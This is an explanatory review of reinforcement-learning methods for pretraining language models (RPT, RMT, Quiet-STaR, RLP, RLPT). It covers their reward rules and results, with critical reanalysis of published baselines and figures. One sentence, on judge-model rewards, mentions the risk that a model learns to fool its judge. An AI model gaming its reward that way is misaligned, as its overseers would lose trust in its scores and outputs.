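Han and colleagues also trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to pick out vectors at right angles to a given one. Reinforcement learning alone raised its accuracy on new questions from 89% to 93%. Fine-tuning on bare answers before reinforcement learning lowered it to 80%, because the model had learned to answer at once and no longer wrote any reasoning for reinforcement learning to improve. Both versions started from a model pretrained in the usual way, so the result is direct evidence about fine-tuning but only indirect evidence about pretraining.

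Han and colleagues suggested beginning with artificial tasks that use a small vocabulary rather than with ordinary text, because an untrained model choosing among about 40,000 possible tokens at every step would almost never produce useful reasoning by chance. RPT avoids this problem by starting with a model that can already reason.

### How RPT scores a prediction

The model reads the text up to some position, writes a chain of thought, and then predicts a continuation. It does this eight times for each position. A rule scores each attempt 1 or 0, and GRPO computes advantages from the scores in the usual way.

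Dong and colleagues call the rule a prefix-matching reward. It compares bytes, which in English text are single letters, spaces and punctuation marks. A prediction that is *l* bytes long earns 1 if it meets two conditions:

- it is identical to the first *l* bytes of the true continuation, and
- it stops where one of the text's tokens ends.

For example, a passage might begin "Electric force grows with charge" and continue "size and decreases with distance squared". Each word in the continuation is probably one token, including the space before it, so the first three tokens of the continuation would end after 5, 9 and 19 bytes.

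| Prediction (with its leading space) | Length in bytes | Identical to the text so far? | Stops at the end of a token? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| size | 5 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| siz | 4 | Yes | No | 0 |
| size and | 9 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| magnitude | 10 | No | – | 0 |

Because the rule compares bytes, it can score predictions that span several tokens or that the model tokenizes differently from the original text. A longer correct prediction gets no more reward than a shorter one, so adding a second word could make a prediction wrong but can't increase its reward. Dong and colleagues also tried checking only the first token and giving partial credit for wrong guesses, with similar results.

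The last row shows the weakness of the task. "Magnitude" is as correct in physics as "size", but it would be scored wrong because this writer didn't use it. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) makes the general objection that a mathematics problem has a definite answer, whereas a text usually has several valid continuations.

RPT's right-or-wrong score also pushes the model towards the single most likely next word, whereas ordinary pretraining teaches it how likely each word is. Suppose that across many similar passages the next word is "size" half the time, "magnitude" 30% of the time and "strength" 20%. Ordinary pretraining penalises the model least when it predicts exactly those proportions. Under RPT, a model that guessed in those proportions would be right 38% of the time (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), while one that always said "size" would be right 50% of the time.

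### Why RPT skips easy tokens

Most tokens in a text are easy to guess. After "This is Coulomb's", almost any model will predict "Law", so all eight attempts succeed and the model learns nothing. Dong and colleagues remove such positions before training. They run a small model with 1.5 billion parameters over the text and calculate the entropy of its 16 most probable next tokens:

H = −Σ p ln p

Entropy measures how spread out the small model's next-token probabilities are. If the model gives one token 99% and another 1%, the entropy is 0.06. If it divides its probability equally among four tokens, the entropy is 1.39. RPT trains only on positions where the entropy is above a threshold.

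But high entropy doesn't mean that reasoning would help. The bank passage opens with "A bank lost", followed by "40". The small model would be very uncertain there, but reasoning couldn't recover the number. After "Each depositor had reason to leave", a model that understands bank runs has a better chance of predicting "before". So the figure that was easiest to turn into a short-answer question is almost impossible to predict, while the explanation becomes usable.

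Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?*, tested the filter directly on mathematical text. They sampled 2,048 tokens from the 20% with the highest entropy. Their model predicted about 48% of these correctly without reasoning. With reasoning, its accuracy rose from 29% to 55% during RPT training, so reasoning ended up only about seven points ahead.

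### What the 14B model learned

Dong and colleagues started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning generated by R1. They trained it for 1,000 steps, with 256 positions per step, and tested it on 200 held-out problems and solutions. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" positions have entropy above 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, so even the easy ones exclude the most predictable tokens.

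| Next-token accuracy (%) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no reasoning | 41.60 | 29.46 | 20.43 |
| Starting model, with reasoning | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| After RPT, with reasoning | 45.11 | 33.56 | 23.75 |

Most of the rise from 3.3% to 45.1% recovers accuracy lost by asking an untrained model to reason about a single token. *LoopRPT* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of drop in a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, whose accuracy on easy tokens fell from 47.5% to 10.7% when it reasoned first. The wording of the instructions is part of the problem. When Dong and colleagues separately compared seven prompts, the starting model's accuracy ranged from 3% to 6%, and they had used the worst prompt for their main experiments. With that prompt, only 8.5% of positions got at least one correct prediction in eight attempts, so more than nine in ten would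 have given no training signal at the start.

RPT beat direct answering by 3.5 points on easy tokens, 4.1 on medium and 3.3 on hard. This made the 14B model about as accurate as DeepSeek's 32B version without reasoning. But the comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same mathematics with ordinary next-token prediction, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with this kind of text.

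Dong and colleagues also fitted a curve to accuracy as a function of training compute, C:

P(C) = A / C^α + P*

A, α and P* are constants chosen to fit the data. A is negative because accuracy rises with compute, and P* is the ceiling that accuracy approaches as the first term shrinks. The fit is close at all three difficulty levels, but this is weak evidence for a scaling law. Each curve has three adjustable constants and only six data points, from step 100 to step 1,200, a roughly twelvefold range of compute. The equation also predicts that the gains will level off, as they would for any accuracy score.

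On general exams, the 14B model improved modestly:

| Model | SuperGPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 14B starting model, no reasoning | 32.0 | 48.4 |
| 32B model, no reasoning | 37.2 | 56.5 |
| 14B starting model, with reasoning | 36.1 | 68.9 |
| 14B after RPT, with reasoning | 39.0 | 71.1 |

The fair comparison is between the last two rows, where the gain is 2.9 points on SuperGPQA and 2.2 on MMLU-Pro. The leads over the 32B model are 1.8 and 14.6 points, and that model had to answer without reasoning. The paper gives these leads as 7 and about 22 points, but those are the leads over the 14B model without reasoning.

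The final experiment tested whether RPT prepares a model for ordinary RLVR. Dong and colleagues trained three models on 256 questions with checkable answers and tested them on another 200:

| Model | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.2 | 52.7 |
| Starting model after ordinary next-token training on the same text | 10.7 | 13.0 |
| Starting model after RPT | 56.3 | 58.3 |

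The RPT model finished 5.6 points ahead of the starting model, but it was already 5.1 points ahead before RLVR began. So RPT gave it a better starting score but did little to make it learn faster.

### Is RPT general-purpose?

Dong and colleagues present RPT as a way to use the whole web for general-purpose reinforcement learning, but all of their training text came from OmniMATH, a collection of 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions. Mathematical solutions suit this method unusually well because the next step often follows from the previous ones, which is seldom true of a news report or a biography.

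The exam results give some reason to think the training carried over to other subjects. On MMLU-Pro, scores rose by 5.5 points in mathematics and 6.5 in business, but also by 4 in health and 2.5 in law, while economics fell by 3. Subject scores move in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 questions per subject, too few to draw firm conclusions from any one change. Even a clear gain on a history exam would show only that practice on mathematics helped with history, which leaves open whether history books make good training material for RPT.

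The starting model is another complication, because it had already learned from R1 to write long chains of thought. Dong and colleagues list both this and the narrow training text as limitations. In *RLP*, Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) later applied RPT to a base model, but mainly to compare it with their own method, which scored higher.

The ordinary-training baseline is the weakest part of the evidence. Its score fell from 51.2% to 10.7%, which can't be a normal result of training on 4,000 mathematics problems. Competition solutions are terse, and training on them alone probably stopped the model from reasoning at length before answering. RPT avoids this problem because it trains the model on its own reasoning. So the comparison shows only that RPT is safer than one particularly harmful way of using the text, and better ways exist.

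The compute required is another obstacle to using the whole web. When other researchers reran RPT, the average response was 872 tokens long. With eight attempts, the model generates about 7,000 tokens to practise predicting one. Even if the filter kept only a fifth of all positions, RPT would generate about 1,400 tokens for every token in the collection.

### Reinforcement Mid-Training

That rerun comes from Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Mid-Training*. They point out that RPT is really a stage between pretraining and the final training, since it starts with a model that can already follow instructions and reason. Their own method, RMT, makes three changes:

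- **Both kinds of training.** The model reasons about a small set of selected tokens and earns a reward for predicting them. It learns all the other tokens by ordinary next-token prediction. The total loss is the reinforcement learning loss plus 0.1 times the ordinary one.
- **A shrinking budget for reasoning.** The target length starts at 800 tokens and falls to 160 by the end of training. Part of the reward depends on length. It is highest when the reasoning exactly meets the target and falls to zero at twice the target.
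- **Easier tokens first.** Training begins mostly with easy and medium tokens and gradually moves to harder ones.

Tian and colleagues also used OmniMATH. All but the last row below start from the same 14B model as RPT:

| Next-token accuracy (%) | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPT, rerun | 48.67 | 35.84 | 23.03 | 35.85 |
| RMT without ordinary prediction | 40.00 | 34.26 | 27.27 | 33.84 |
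| RMT | 62.50 | 43.96 | 34.14 | 46.87 |
| RMT, starting from Qwen3-14B | 76.92 | 55.79 | 44.64 | 59.12 |

RMT also cut the average response from 872 tokens to 188. In the second row, RMT without ordinary prediction does slightly worse than RPT, so the improvement depends on ordinary prediction. Tian and colleagues didn't test ordinary prediction without reinforcement learning, which would have shown whether the rewards were needed. There is also some reason to doubt the exact scores. Several match simple fractions, such as 76.92% (10 out of 13) and 62.50% (5 out of 8), which suggests that some groups contained very few tokens.

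They then gave each model RLVR on 4,096 mathematics problems and tested it on 600 more. The starting model, with no extra training before RLVR, rose from 23.0% to 51.0%, the RPT model from 23.2% to 48.5%, and the RMT model from 24.1% to 54.7%. After RLVR, the RPT model therefore scored slightly lower than the starting model, the reverse of what Dong and colleagues found. The two tests use different questions and allow answers of different lengths (4,096 tokens here, 32,000 in the original), so this isn't a clean failure to replicate, but it does make the original 5.6-point lead look less robust.

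### A fairer baseline

Tang, Fang and colleagues made the missing comparison. They had 421,000 short solutions from a mathematics forum, like those used for RPT, and 152,000 long chains of thought written by a DeepSeek model. Starting from the base model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, they used the short solutions in different ways, then applied the same RLVR to each version. The simplest way was to fine-tune on both kinds of text together, so that the model still trained on examples of long reasoning alongside the short solutions.

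| Training before RLVR | Six mathematics tests, after RLVR | GPQA-Diamond, after RLVR | MMLU-Pro, after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning only | 59.0 | 56.9 | 74.0 |
| Short solutions, then long reasoning | 51.7 | 54.6 | 71.1 |
| Long reasoning, then RPT on short solutions | 64.2 | 57.7 | 74.0 |
| Both kinds of text mixed | 67.4 | 61.0 | 75.8 |

In mathematics, RPT added about 5 points to what long reasoning alone achieved. Mixing the texts added more than 8 points and took less than a sixtieth of the computing time. A version that predicted whole sentences did about as well as RPT. Outside mathematics, RPT added less than a point on GPQA-Diamond and almost nothing on MMLU-Pro, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it teaches general reasoning.

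Before RLVR, the mixed model looked by far the worst, averaging about 25% on the mathematics tests against 51% for the RPT model. It sometimes skipped its reasoning or gave its answer in the wrong form, and RLVR quickly corrected this. Dong and colleagues' collapsed baseline may have had a similar problem, but its training text contained no long reasoning and it had only 256 questions to recover with.

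RPT is so slow that it covered far fewer of the short solutions than fine-tuning did. To check whether this explained the gap, Tang, Fang and colleagues ran RPT on the mixed model, which had already been trained on all of them. After RLVR, its scores on the four reported tests were about one point lower with RPT than without it.

As the model learned to predict tokens, its reasoning became shorter and settled into a few templates that completed the nearby phrase. Changing the training to keep the reasoning long and varied slightly lowered the final scores, so the templates were apparently a good way to earn this reward. The training text was again all mathematics, and the experiments used only one mixing ratio, so the results may not hold for other kinds of writing.

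## Predicting the next token, scored by how much the reasoning helped

RPT scores every wrong guess zero, whether the model gave the right word a fairly high probability or almost none. A reward based on that probability distinguishes these cases, so it can provide a signal even when every guess is wrong. Researchers tried such a reward in 2024, a year before RPT.

### Quiet-STaR

Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, wanted a model to learn reasoning from ordinary web text. An earlier method, STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), had a model attempt questions from existing datasets and trained it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Quiet-STaR needs no questions:

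1. After every token of a text, the model writes several short thoughts. It does this for all positions in parallel to save time.
2. A small added network blends the prediction made after the thought with the one made without it. This limits the damage from early thoughts, which tend to make predictions worse.
3. Each thought earns a reward that depends on the next few tokens of the text:

reward = ln(probability of those tokens with this thought) − ln(average probability over the thoughts at this position)

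The reward covers several tokens because a thought may help predict the meaning of what follows without helping predict the exact next word. Zelikman and colleagues ignored negative rewards, which made training more stable, and continued ordinary next-token training at the same time.

They trained Mistral 7B, an open base model, on technical web pages (OpenWebMath) or more general ones (C4). The tests covered school mathematics and everyday reasoning, and the model received no training on either:

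| Test | Before training | Technical pages | General pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.9 | 10.9 | 8.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 36.3 | 47.2 | 42.6 |

General pages produced roughly half the improvement of technical ones. The mathematics scores are low because the model had to answer without showing its working. When it could write out its steps, and the researchers took the most common of eight answers, Quiet-STaR raised the score from 40.6% to 47.7%. That test had only 128 problems, so the difference is about nine.

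The thoughts hardly improved predictions of the average token. They helped mainly with hard ones, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. On a page about magnesium nitride, a thought that recalled the chemical reaction helped predict that the procedure begins by heating the metal. Other useful thoughts were little more than rough drafts of the next phrase, and these are rewarded in the same way as reasoning.

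The finished model still has to write a thought at every token, which makes it slow to use. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) tries to avoid this slowdown by training the model in stages, ending with ordinary prediction without written thoughts.

### How RLP works

Hatamizadeh and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, took up the idea in 2025 with much longer thoughts, of up to 2,048 tokens. Their method, RLP, picks one random position in each document, and the model writes 16 thoughts about what comes next. Each thought earns

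r = ln p(next token, with the thought) − ln q(next token, without a thought)

Here p is the probability from the model being trained, and q is the probability from a copy of it. After each training step, the copy's parameters move 0.1% of the way towards the model's.

The paper calls r the information gain. Its average over possible continuations of the text is how much the thought reduces the ordinary pretraining loss.

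Take the bank passage, stopped after "Each depositor had reason to leave", so that the next word is "before". Suppose the copy gives this word a probability of 0.2. Thought A works out that the money may run out, which raises the probability to 0.5. Thought B is about interest rates and lowers it to 0.1. (All these numbers are invented.)

- Thought A earns ln 0.5 − ln 0.2 = +0.92.
- Thought B earns ln 0.1 − ln 0.2 = −0.69.

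RLP then compares each thought with the others at the same position. With G thoughts, the advantage is

A = G / (G − 1) × (r − group mean)

The group mean is 0.11 and G is 2, so the advantages are +1.61 for thought A and −1.61 for thought B. Training makes the tokens of A more likely and those of B less likely. Unlike ordinary pretraining or JEPO, RLP doesn't train the model directly on the correct next token.

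The logarithm in RLP's reward removes one weakness of RPT, its bias towards always predicting the most likely word. Under RLP, a thought's average reward is highest when it leads the model to give each possible next word its true probability.

The objection that a text usually has several valid continuations also applies to RLP, though less strongly. In the passage on electricity, a thought that sensibly favours "magnitude" loses reward because the writer chose "size". This evens out only over many similar passages. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems, but it does not use ordinary text.

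### The copy cancels out

Although RLP's reward compares the model with a copy that doesn't think, the copy has no effect on training. Its score is the same for every thought at a given position, so it disappears when RLP subtracts the group mean. Write s for the log-probability of the next token with a thought, s̄ for the average of s over the group, and b for the copy's log-probability. Then r = s − b, the group mean is s̄ − b, and

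r − group mean = (s − b) − (s̄ − b) = s − s̄

Changing the copy in the bank example changes both rewards but neither advantage:

| Copy's probability for "before" | Reward, A | Reward, B | Advantage, A | Advantage, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +3.91 | +2.30 | +1.61 | −1.61 |
| 0.2 | +0.92 | −0.69 | +1.61 | −1.61 |
| 0.9 | −0.59 | −2.20 | +1.61 | −1.61 |

As written, RLP therefore makes the same update as a method that rewards log-probability alone. In the last row, both thoughts make the right word less likely than no thought would, yet training still reinforces thought A. Flooring the reward at zero, as RLPR does, would prevent this.

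The paper's appendix doesn't restore the copy's influence. Hatamizadeh and colleagues acknowledge there that RLP can reinforce the least harmful of several harmful thoughts. They argue, correctly, that this still improves predictions on average, but the argument holds equally well without a copy. They also credit the copy with preventing false gains and, on NVIDIA's project page, with stabilising training, but it can't do either if it drops out of the update. The appendix mentions "advantage clipping" without defining it. Clipping the rewards before the group comparison would make the copy matter, but clipping the advantages afterwards would not, and the published algorithm does neither.

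One experiment in the appendix fits the cancellation well. Hatamizadeh and colleagues tried four update speeds for the copy, giving its old parameters a weight of between 99% and 99.95% at each step. After 200 steps, the starting parameters would have a weight of 13% in the fastest copy and 90% in the slowest. Yet the average scores were within 0.7 points of each other, at 38.8, 39.2, 39.5 and 39.2. The paper describes this as a clear peak, but random variation between runs could easily explain it.

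The experiments are still a valid test of training with a log-probability reward, but they can't show that it helps to compare the model with a version that doesn't think. The comparison is still useful as a measurement, because the average of r shows whether thinking improves the predictions at all.

### Results before and after post-training

Hatamizadeh and colleagues presented RLP at ICLR 2026. In their main experiment, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 1 billion tokens of academic papers, mathematics textbooks and web data, using either RLP or continued pretraining. They then gave each version the same post-training, with fine-tuning on about 456,000 worked solutions and RLVR on 7,500 mathematics problems.

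They also applied RLP to Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, an NVIDIA model with a different architecture. They took a version already trained on 19.8 trillion tokens and applied RLP for 250 million tokens. The comparison model instead continued ordinary pretraining to 20 trillion tokens.

| Model | Average before post-training | Average after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, base model | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| 1.7B, continued pretraining | 30.9 | 39.9 |
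| 1.7B, RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |
| 12B, ordinary pretraining | 42.8 | 65.3 |
| 12B, RLP | 61.3 | 68.1 |

(The averages for the 1.7B model are slightly wrong, because the paper adds up five mathematics scores and divides by six. The correct figures are 31.9, 32.9 and 38.1 before post-training, and 41.6, 42.2 and 44.9 after it. RLP's lead barely changes.)

The gains shrink with post-training, although the paper states that they compound. The 12B model's lead falls from 18.5 points to 2.8, and the small model's lead over continued pretraining halves, from 5.2 to 2.6. Ordinary post-training evidently also provides most of what RLP adds at first.

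Much of RLP's improvement probably comes from the model learning to reason before answering and then give the answer in the expected form. RLP raised the 12B model's score on MMLU-Pro from 24.2% to 53.1%, and it seems unlikely that predicting one word in each of perhaps 150,000 documents taught it that much physics and law. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) offers a possible explanation: giving a base model the right opening words can account for a large part of the improvement from reinforcement learning, and in several cases all of it. The paper doesn't test RLP, and it reports no effective opening for Llama 3.1 8B, so the explanation may apply only to some models.

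The smaller leads after post-training are therefore better evidence that RLP has a benefit of its own. The 12B result is impressive in that the comparison model was trained on about 200 billion more tokens of ordinary text. But two thirds of RLP's lead in mathematics comes from AMC23, which has only 40 problems.

The science results for the 12B model conflict. When each model gives its most probable answer, RLP leads by 64.5% to 58.9%. When the score is an average over four randomly sampled answers, RLP trails by 64.8% to 66.9%. The comparison model's MMLU-Pro score is 73.2% with sampling and 61.8% without, a surprisingly large difference for a test with thousands of questions. If the higher figure is a mistake, RLP probably leads on both measures.

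For the small model, continued pretraining was also a weak baseline outside mathematics. It lowered the score on MMLU, an older and easier version of MMLU-Pro, from 50.1% to 42.0%, while RLP raised it to 56.1%. In mathematics, RLP beat continued pretraining by only 1.2 points.

### Equal text and equal computation

The comparison for the 1.7B model above gives RLP and continued pretraining the same amount of text, but not the same amount of computation. RLP uses far more computation on that text because the model writes 16 thoughts for each token it learns from.

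Hatamizadeh and colleagues ran a separate experiment that also matched computation. They used Nemotron-CrossThink, a collection of mathematical and general reasoning questions with answers:

| Training of Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Source tokens | Mathematics | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.0 | 34.5 | 34.2 |
| Continued pretraining, same text | 170 million | 37.1 | 35.8 | 35.0 |
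| Continued pretraining, similar computation | 6 billion | 43.9 | 37.7 | 38.0 |
| RLP | 170 million | 49.8 | 42.5 | 43.4 |

(The average also includes science scores from sampled answers. It starts at 34.2 instead of 30.3 mainly because these tests leave out the very hard AIME problems.)

RLP beats the computation-matched baseline by 5.3 points. The appendix once lists this lead as 7.8 points, but that figure uses the score of a different baseline, trained on 1 billion tokens.

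The computation seems fairly matched between RLP and the baseline. RLP ran for 200 steps with 512 documents each, and the model wrote about 1.6 million thoughts, or about 16 for each document. If every thought reached the maximum length, they would total 3.4 billion tokens. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes about 6, so each thought token takes a third more computation than an ordinary training token. The thoughts therefore take as much computation as continued pretraining on about 4.5 billion tokens. The baseline used 6 billion, and the difference leaves some computation for reading the documents. RLP would still take longer to run, because generation is slower than training for the same number of operations.

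The baseline's settings are a more serious concern. Its batches held 6 million tokens, so training on 170 million tokens gave only about 28 updates, too few to expect much change. The 6-billion-token run had about 1,000 updates, but its learning rate, which controls the size of each update, never exceeded 0.000001. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) used a peak rate 400 times higher to pretrain a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch. Continued pretraining usually needs a lower rate than that, but the RLP paper reports no search for the best rate.

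Because Nemotron-CrossThink already contains questions and answers, the experiment could also have included ordinary RLVR to test whether predicting a random token works as well as answering the question. The 6-billion-token baseline also had no post-training, so nobody knows how much of the 5.3-point lead would remain after post-training.

### RLP against RPT

Hatamizadeh and colleagues also trained the same small base model with RPT and compared it with their own method in two settings. In the first, both methods used the same amount of text from the mathematics collection OmniMATH, and RPT could use several tokens per document. In the second, both trained on Nemotron-CrossThink with the same number of target tokens, which the paper treats as equal computation.

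| Setting | Method | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text | RPT | 47.5 | 35.9 |
| Same text | RLP | 49.6 | 37.1 |
| Same number of target tokens | RPT | 36.7 | 34.4 |
| Same number of target tokens | RLP | 46.0 | 38.8 |

RLP's lead over RPT is modest when RPT has more targets and large when both have the same number. With equal numbers, RPT barely changed the model's scores, which ended at 36.0 in mathematics and 34.5 in science. This makes sense because RPT's reward was nearly always zero at first even for the 14B reasoning model that Dong and colleagues used, and a small base model would probably do worse. When all 16 guesses are wrong, RLP still gives the highest reward to the thought that made the right word most likely.

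The team that designed RLP ran both methods, so RPT may not have had its best settings. Neither comparison includes the mixed fine-tuning that beat RPT in experiments by Tang, Fang and colleagues.

### Web pages, papers and textbooks

The strongest argument for RLP is that it should work on any text. RPT's published experiments used only mathematics, but Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 170 million tokens from each of six sources:

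| Source | Mathematics | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 34.5 | 34.2 |
| OmniMATH (competition problems) | 46.5 | 40.3 | 41.4 |
| OpenThoughts (worked reasoning) | 47.6 | 40.8 | 41.5 |
| Nemotron-CrossThink | 49.8 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Academic papers | 47.7 | 40.6 | 41.7 |
| Mathematics textbooks | 48.1 | 40.5 | 41.6 |
| Web data | 48.9 | 40.8 | 42.1 |

The web data worked better than the mathematics textbooks, even for mathematics. Hatamizadeh and colleagues conclude that ordinary text contains a general reasoning signal that RLP can use. However, the paper describes the web data as question-and-answer pairs from web pages, so at least part of it may be easier to learn from than raw pages.

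The scores are also closer together than they should be if the model learned mainly from what each text contains. A second experiment, on parts of Nemotron-CrossThink, gave a similar result. Training only on science raised the mathematics average to 49.2, compared with 48.2 for training only on mathematics. (The paper's discussion states the opposite.) More text didn't help either, since a run on 1 billion tokens of mixed papers, textbooks and web data averaged 40.9, lower than any of the six shorter runs.

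This suggests that RLP mostly teaches the model to reason before answering, and that almost any readable text can be used to teach it. Repeating the training with each document's next token swapped for one from another document could test this. If the scores still rose, the content of the text would matter little.

The paper presents RLP as rewarding every position in a document, but the experiments used only one position per document to save computation. Each 170-million-token run therefore rewarded predictions of only about 102,000 tokens, or one in 1,660. That is enough to change a model's habits but not to teach it much of what the documents contain.

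The limit on the length of the thoughts mattered far more than the source. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the model averaged 42.2. With a limit of 512, it averaged 24.7, below the untrained model's 34.0, and with 64 it scored under 3% in school mathematics, down from 54%. The model had presumably learned to stop before it finished working out an answer. Raising the limit from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens made no difference, and neither did using 32 thoughts per position instead of 16.

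In one published example of a thought on ordinary text, a news item about a school ornament competition stops after "The four winning classes will". The thought is that the article is explaining how the contest works and will probably go on to say what the winners receive. This may well make the next word easier to predict, but it involves recognising a type of article more than reasoning about its subject.

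### Starting earlier

RLP also improved a 12B model that had been trained on only 4 trillion of its 20 trillion pretraining tokens. After 1 billion tokens of RLP, its score in school mathematics rose from 29.6% to 81.4%. Its MMLU score rose only from 11.6% to 13.1%. Random choice among four options would give 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. The experiment did not compare RLP with continued pretraining.

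Bansal and colleagues got reinforcement learning to work much earlier, using ordinary checkable answers instead of a reward for predicting text. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied RLVR on mathematics problems at different points in pretraining. After 4 billion tokens, RLVR raised accuracy in school mathematics from about 2% to 18%, although some runs at this stage failed. After 10 billion, it matched the usual sequence of fine-tuning followed by RLVR.

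Pretraining data still mattered. On harder problems, RLVR benefited more from 10 billion extra tokens of pretraining text, mostly mathematics and reasoning, than from a model four times the size.

### Related rewards and later variants

All published results for RLP appear to come from the group that designed it. Because the copy cancels out, the closest independent test is the log-probability reward that Kwiatkowski and colleagues studied. They compute advantages the same way, by comparing each rollout with the average of the others, but they reward predicting a whole reference answer and also train the model on that answer directly.

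Their results were discouraging for proofs and for other long answers. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions with written responses, the reasoning of a 3B Llama model shrank from 134 tokens to 14, and the model predicted answers only as well as it did after fine-tuning without reasoning. They suspected that training on the answers was overpowering the reinforcement learning, so they first taught the model to predict answers after a chain of thought. The reasoning then stayed long, but the predictions were still no better than after fine-tuning without reasoning. RLP may avoid this problem because it predicts a single token and never trains on it directly, but nobody has tested the two designs side by side.

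Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, show that ordinary pretraining is a simple form of reinforcement learning. The model picks one token and receives a reward of 1/p if it is right and 0 otherwise, where p is the probability it gave that token. At p = 0.2, it would be right one time in five and receive a reward of 5. On average, this produces exactly the usual pretraining update. They then changed the reward so that the model concentrated more of its probability on the right token, and later RLVR in mathematics worked better. Their method generates no thoughts, so it avoids RLP's main computational burden.

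*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) keeps the thoughts but replaces the probability reward with a judge model. It first fine-tunes a model on pretraining text with thoughts inserted. The model then writes a thought and a longer continuation, and the judge gives a reward of 1 if the continuation matches the original closely enough. A judge can accept "magnitude" where the writer chose "size", which neither RPT nor RLP can do at a single position. But this brings back the extra compute a judge needs and the risk that the model learns to fool it.

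## Predicting whole sentences and masked passages

Whether the next token is "size" or "magnitude" depends largely on the writer's style. A whole sentence depends more on what the writer means, so predicting it should be better practice in reasoning. But the same meaning can be written in many ways, and an exact-match rule would reject nearly all of them. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had models predict sentences and used a judge model to compare the meaning of each prediction with the original.

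### How RLPT works

Li and colleagues, most of them at Tencent, call their method RLPT:

1. They collect web text, including Wikipedia, scientific papers and online discussions. They remove duplicates, personal information, low-quality pages and overlaps with tests.
2. A standard program splits each document into sentences and drops the very short ones. (Having a language model divide the text into reasoning steps instead brought no clear improvement.)
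3. The model gets one of two tasks. In next-segment prediction, it sees the text up to some point and predicts the next sentence. In middle-segment prediction, it also sees the sentence after the missing one.
4. The model reasons and then writes its prediction. It makes eight attempts.
5. A judge model gives each prediction 1 or 0, and GRPO turns the scores into advantages.

A base model rarely follows such instructions well enough to begin reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues therefore first fine-tune it briefly on instruction-following examples, a step they call a cold start.

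### Strict and prefix rewards

At first, the judge accepted a prediction only if it meant exactly the same as the next sentence. This worked poorly because sentences vary widely in how much they contain. In a worked solution, one sentence may give a single formula and another may solve a whole sub-problem. The model often predicted several sentences' worth of content and received no reward, even when all of it was right.

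Li and colleagues then switched to a prefix reward. The judge compares a prediction with the next several sentences and accepts it if it means the same as the beginning of that text. RPT's rule for tokens works similarly but compares bytes instead of meanings. With the prefix reward, the model's responses grew longer during training and its mathematics scores improved more. Li and colleagues attribute the better scores to the longer responses, although a more reliable reward could explain both.

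Li, Li and colleagues (2026) presented a revised version under the same title at ACL, a leading language technology conference. It repeats the comparison on a 1.7B model and again finds that the prefix reward works better. But even with that reward, all eight predictions failed on roughly 70% or more of the sentences, so most sentences were not effective examples.

Like RPT's rule, the prefix reward makes short predictions safer than long ones. In the ACL version, the judge is instructed not to accept simplified or summarised text, which should reduce the reward for very vague predictions.

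### The bank passage

RLPT never asks for a document's first or last sentence, so suppose that the bank passage comes from the beginning of a longer article.

The sentence after "A bank lost 40 million of its 100 million in deposits in two days" in the article explains why depositors hurried. A model that understands bank runs might write that people rushed to withdraw their money before it ran out, and the judge would probably accept this. RLPT can therefore use the explanation that was hard to turn into a short-answer question. But the article could just as easily have explained next what started the panic.

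Seeing the following sentence helps more if the missing one is "The central bank lent to it only on the third day". The next sentence reports that most historians wanted an earlier loan, so the model can infer that the loan came late. It still can't know that this was on the third day, and a careful judge would reject a prediction without that detail. (The ACL version would probably skip this sentence, because it drops those under 16 tokens.)

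The disagreement among historians is the hardest part to predict. These are some reasonable continuations after the third sentence, with the scores a careful judge would probably give:

| Prediction | Strict reward | Prefix reward |
|---|---|---|
| Most historians believe it should have lent earlier, although others argue that a rescue would have rewarded recklessness. | 1 | 1 |
| Most historians believe it should have lent earlier. | 0 | 1 |
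| The loan ended the run, and the bank survived. | 0 | 0 |
| Economists still disagree about when a central bank should step in. | 0 | 0 |

The last two could be true and would fit the article, but this writer said something else. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the central bank should have lent sooner. If the article had reported that most historians approved of the delay, RLPT would have rewarded the model for predicting that.

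### Results against the cold-start model

The 2025 version compares each model after RLPT with the same model after only the cold start:

| Model | Training | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | SuperGPQA | Average of six general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Cold start | 34.7 | 16.7 | 15.8 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RLPT | 36.2 | 28.3 | 19.2 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Cold start | 59.7 | 31.3 | 32.3 | 50.6 |
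| Qwen3-4B | RLPT | 64.8 | 39.4 | 34.3 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Cold start | 64.9 | 45.5 | 37.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLPT | 68.3 | 47.5 | 40.1 | 59.1 |

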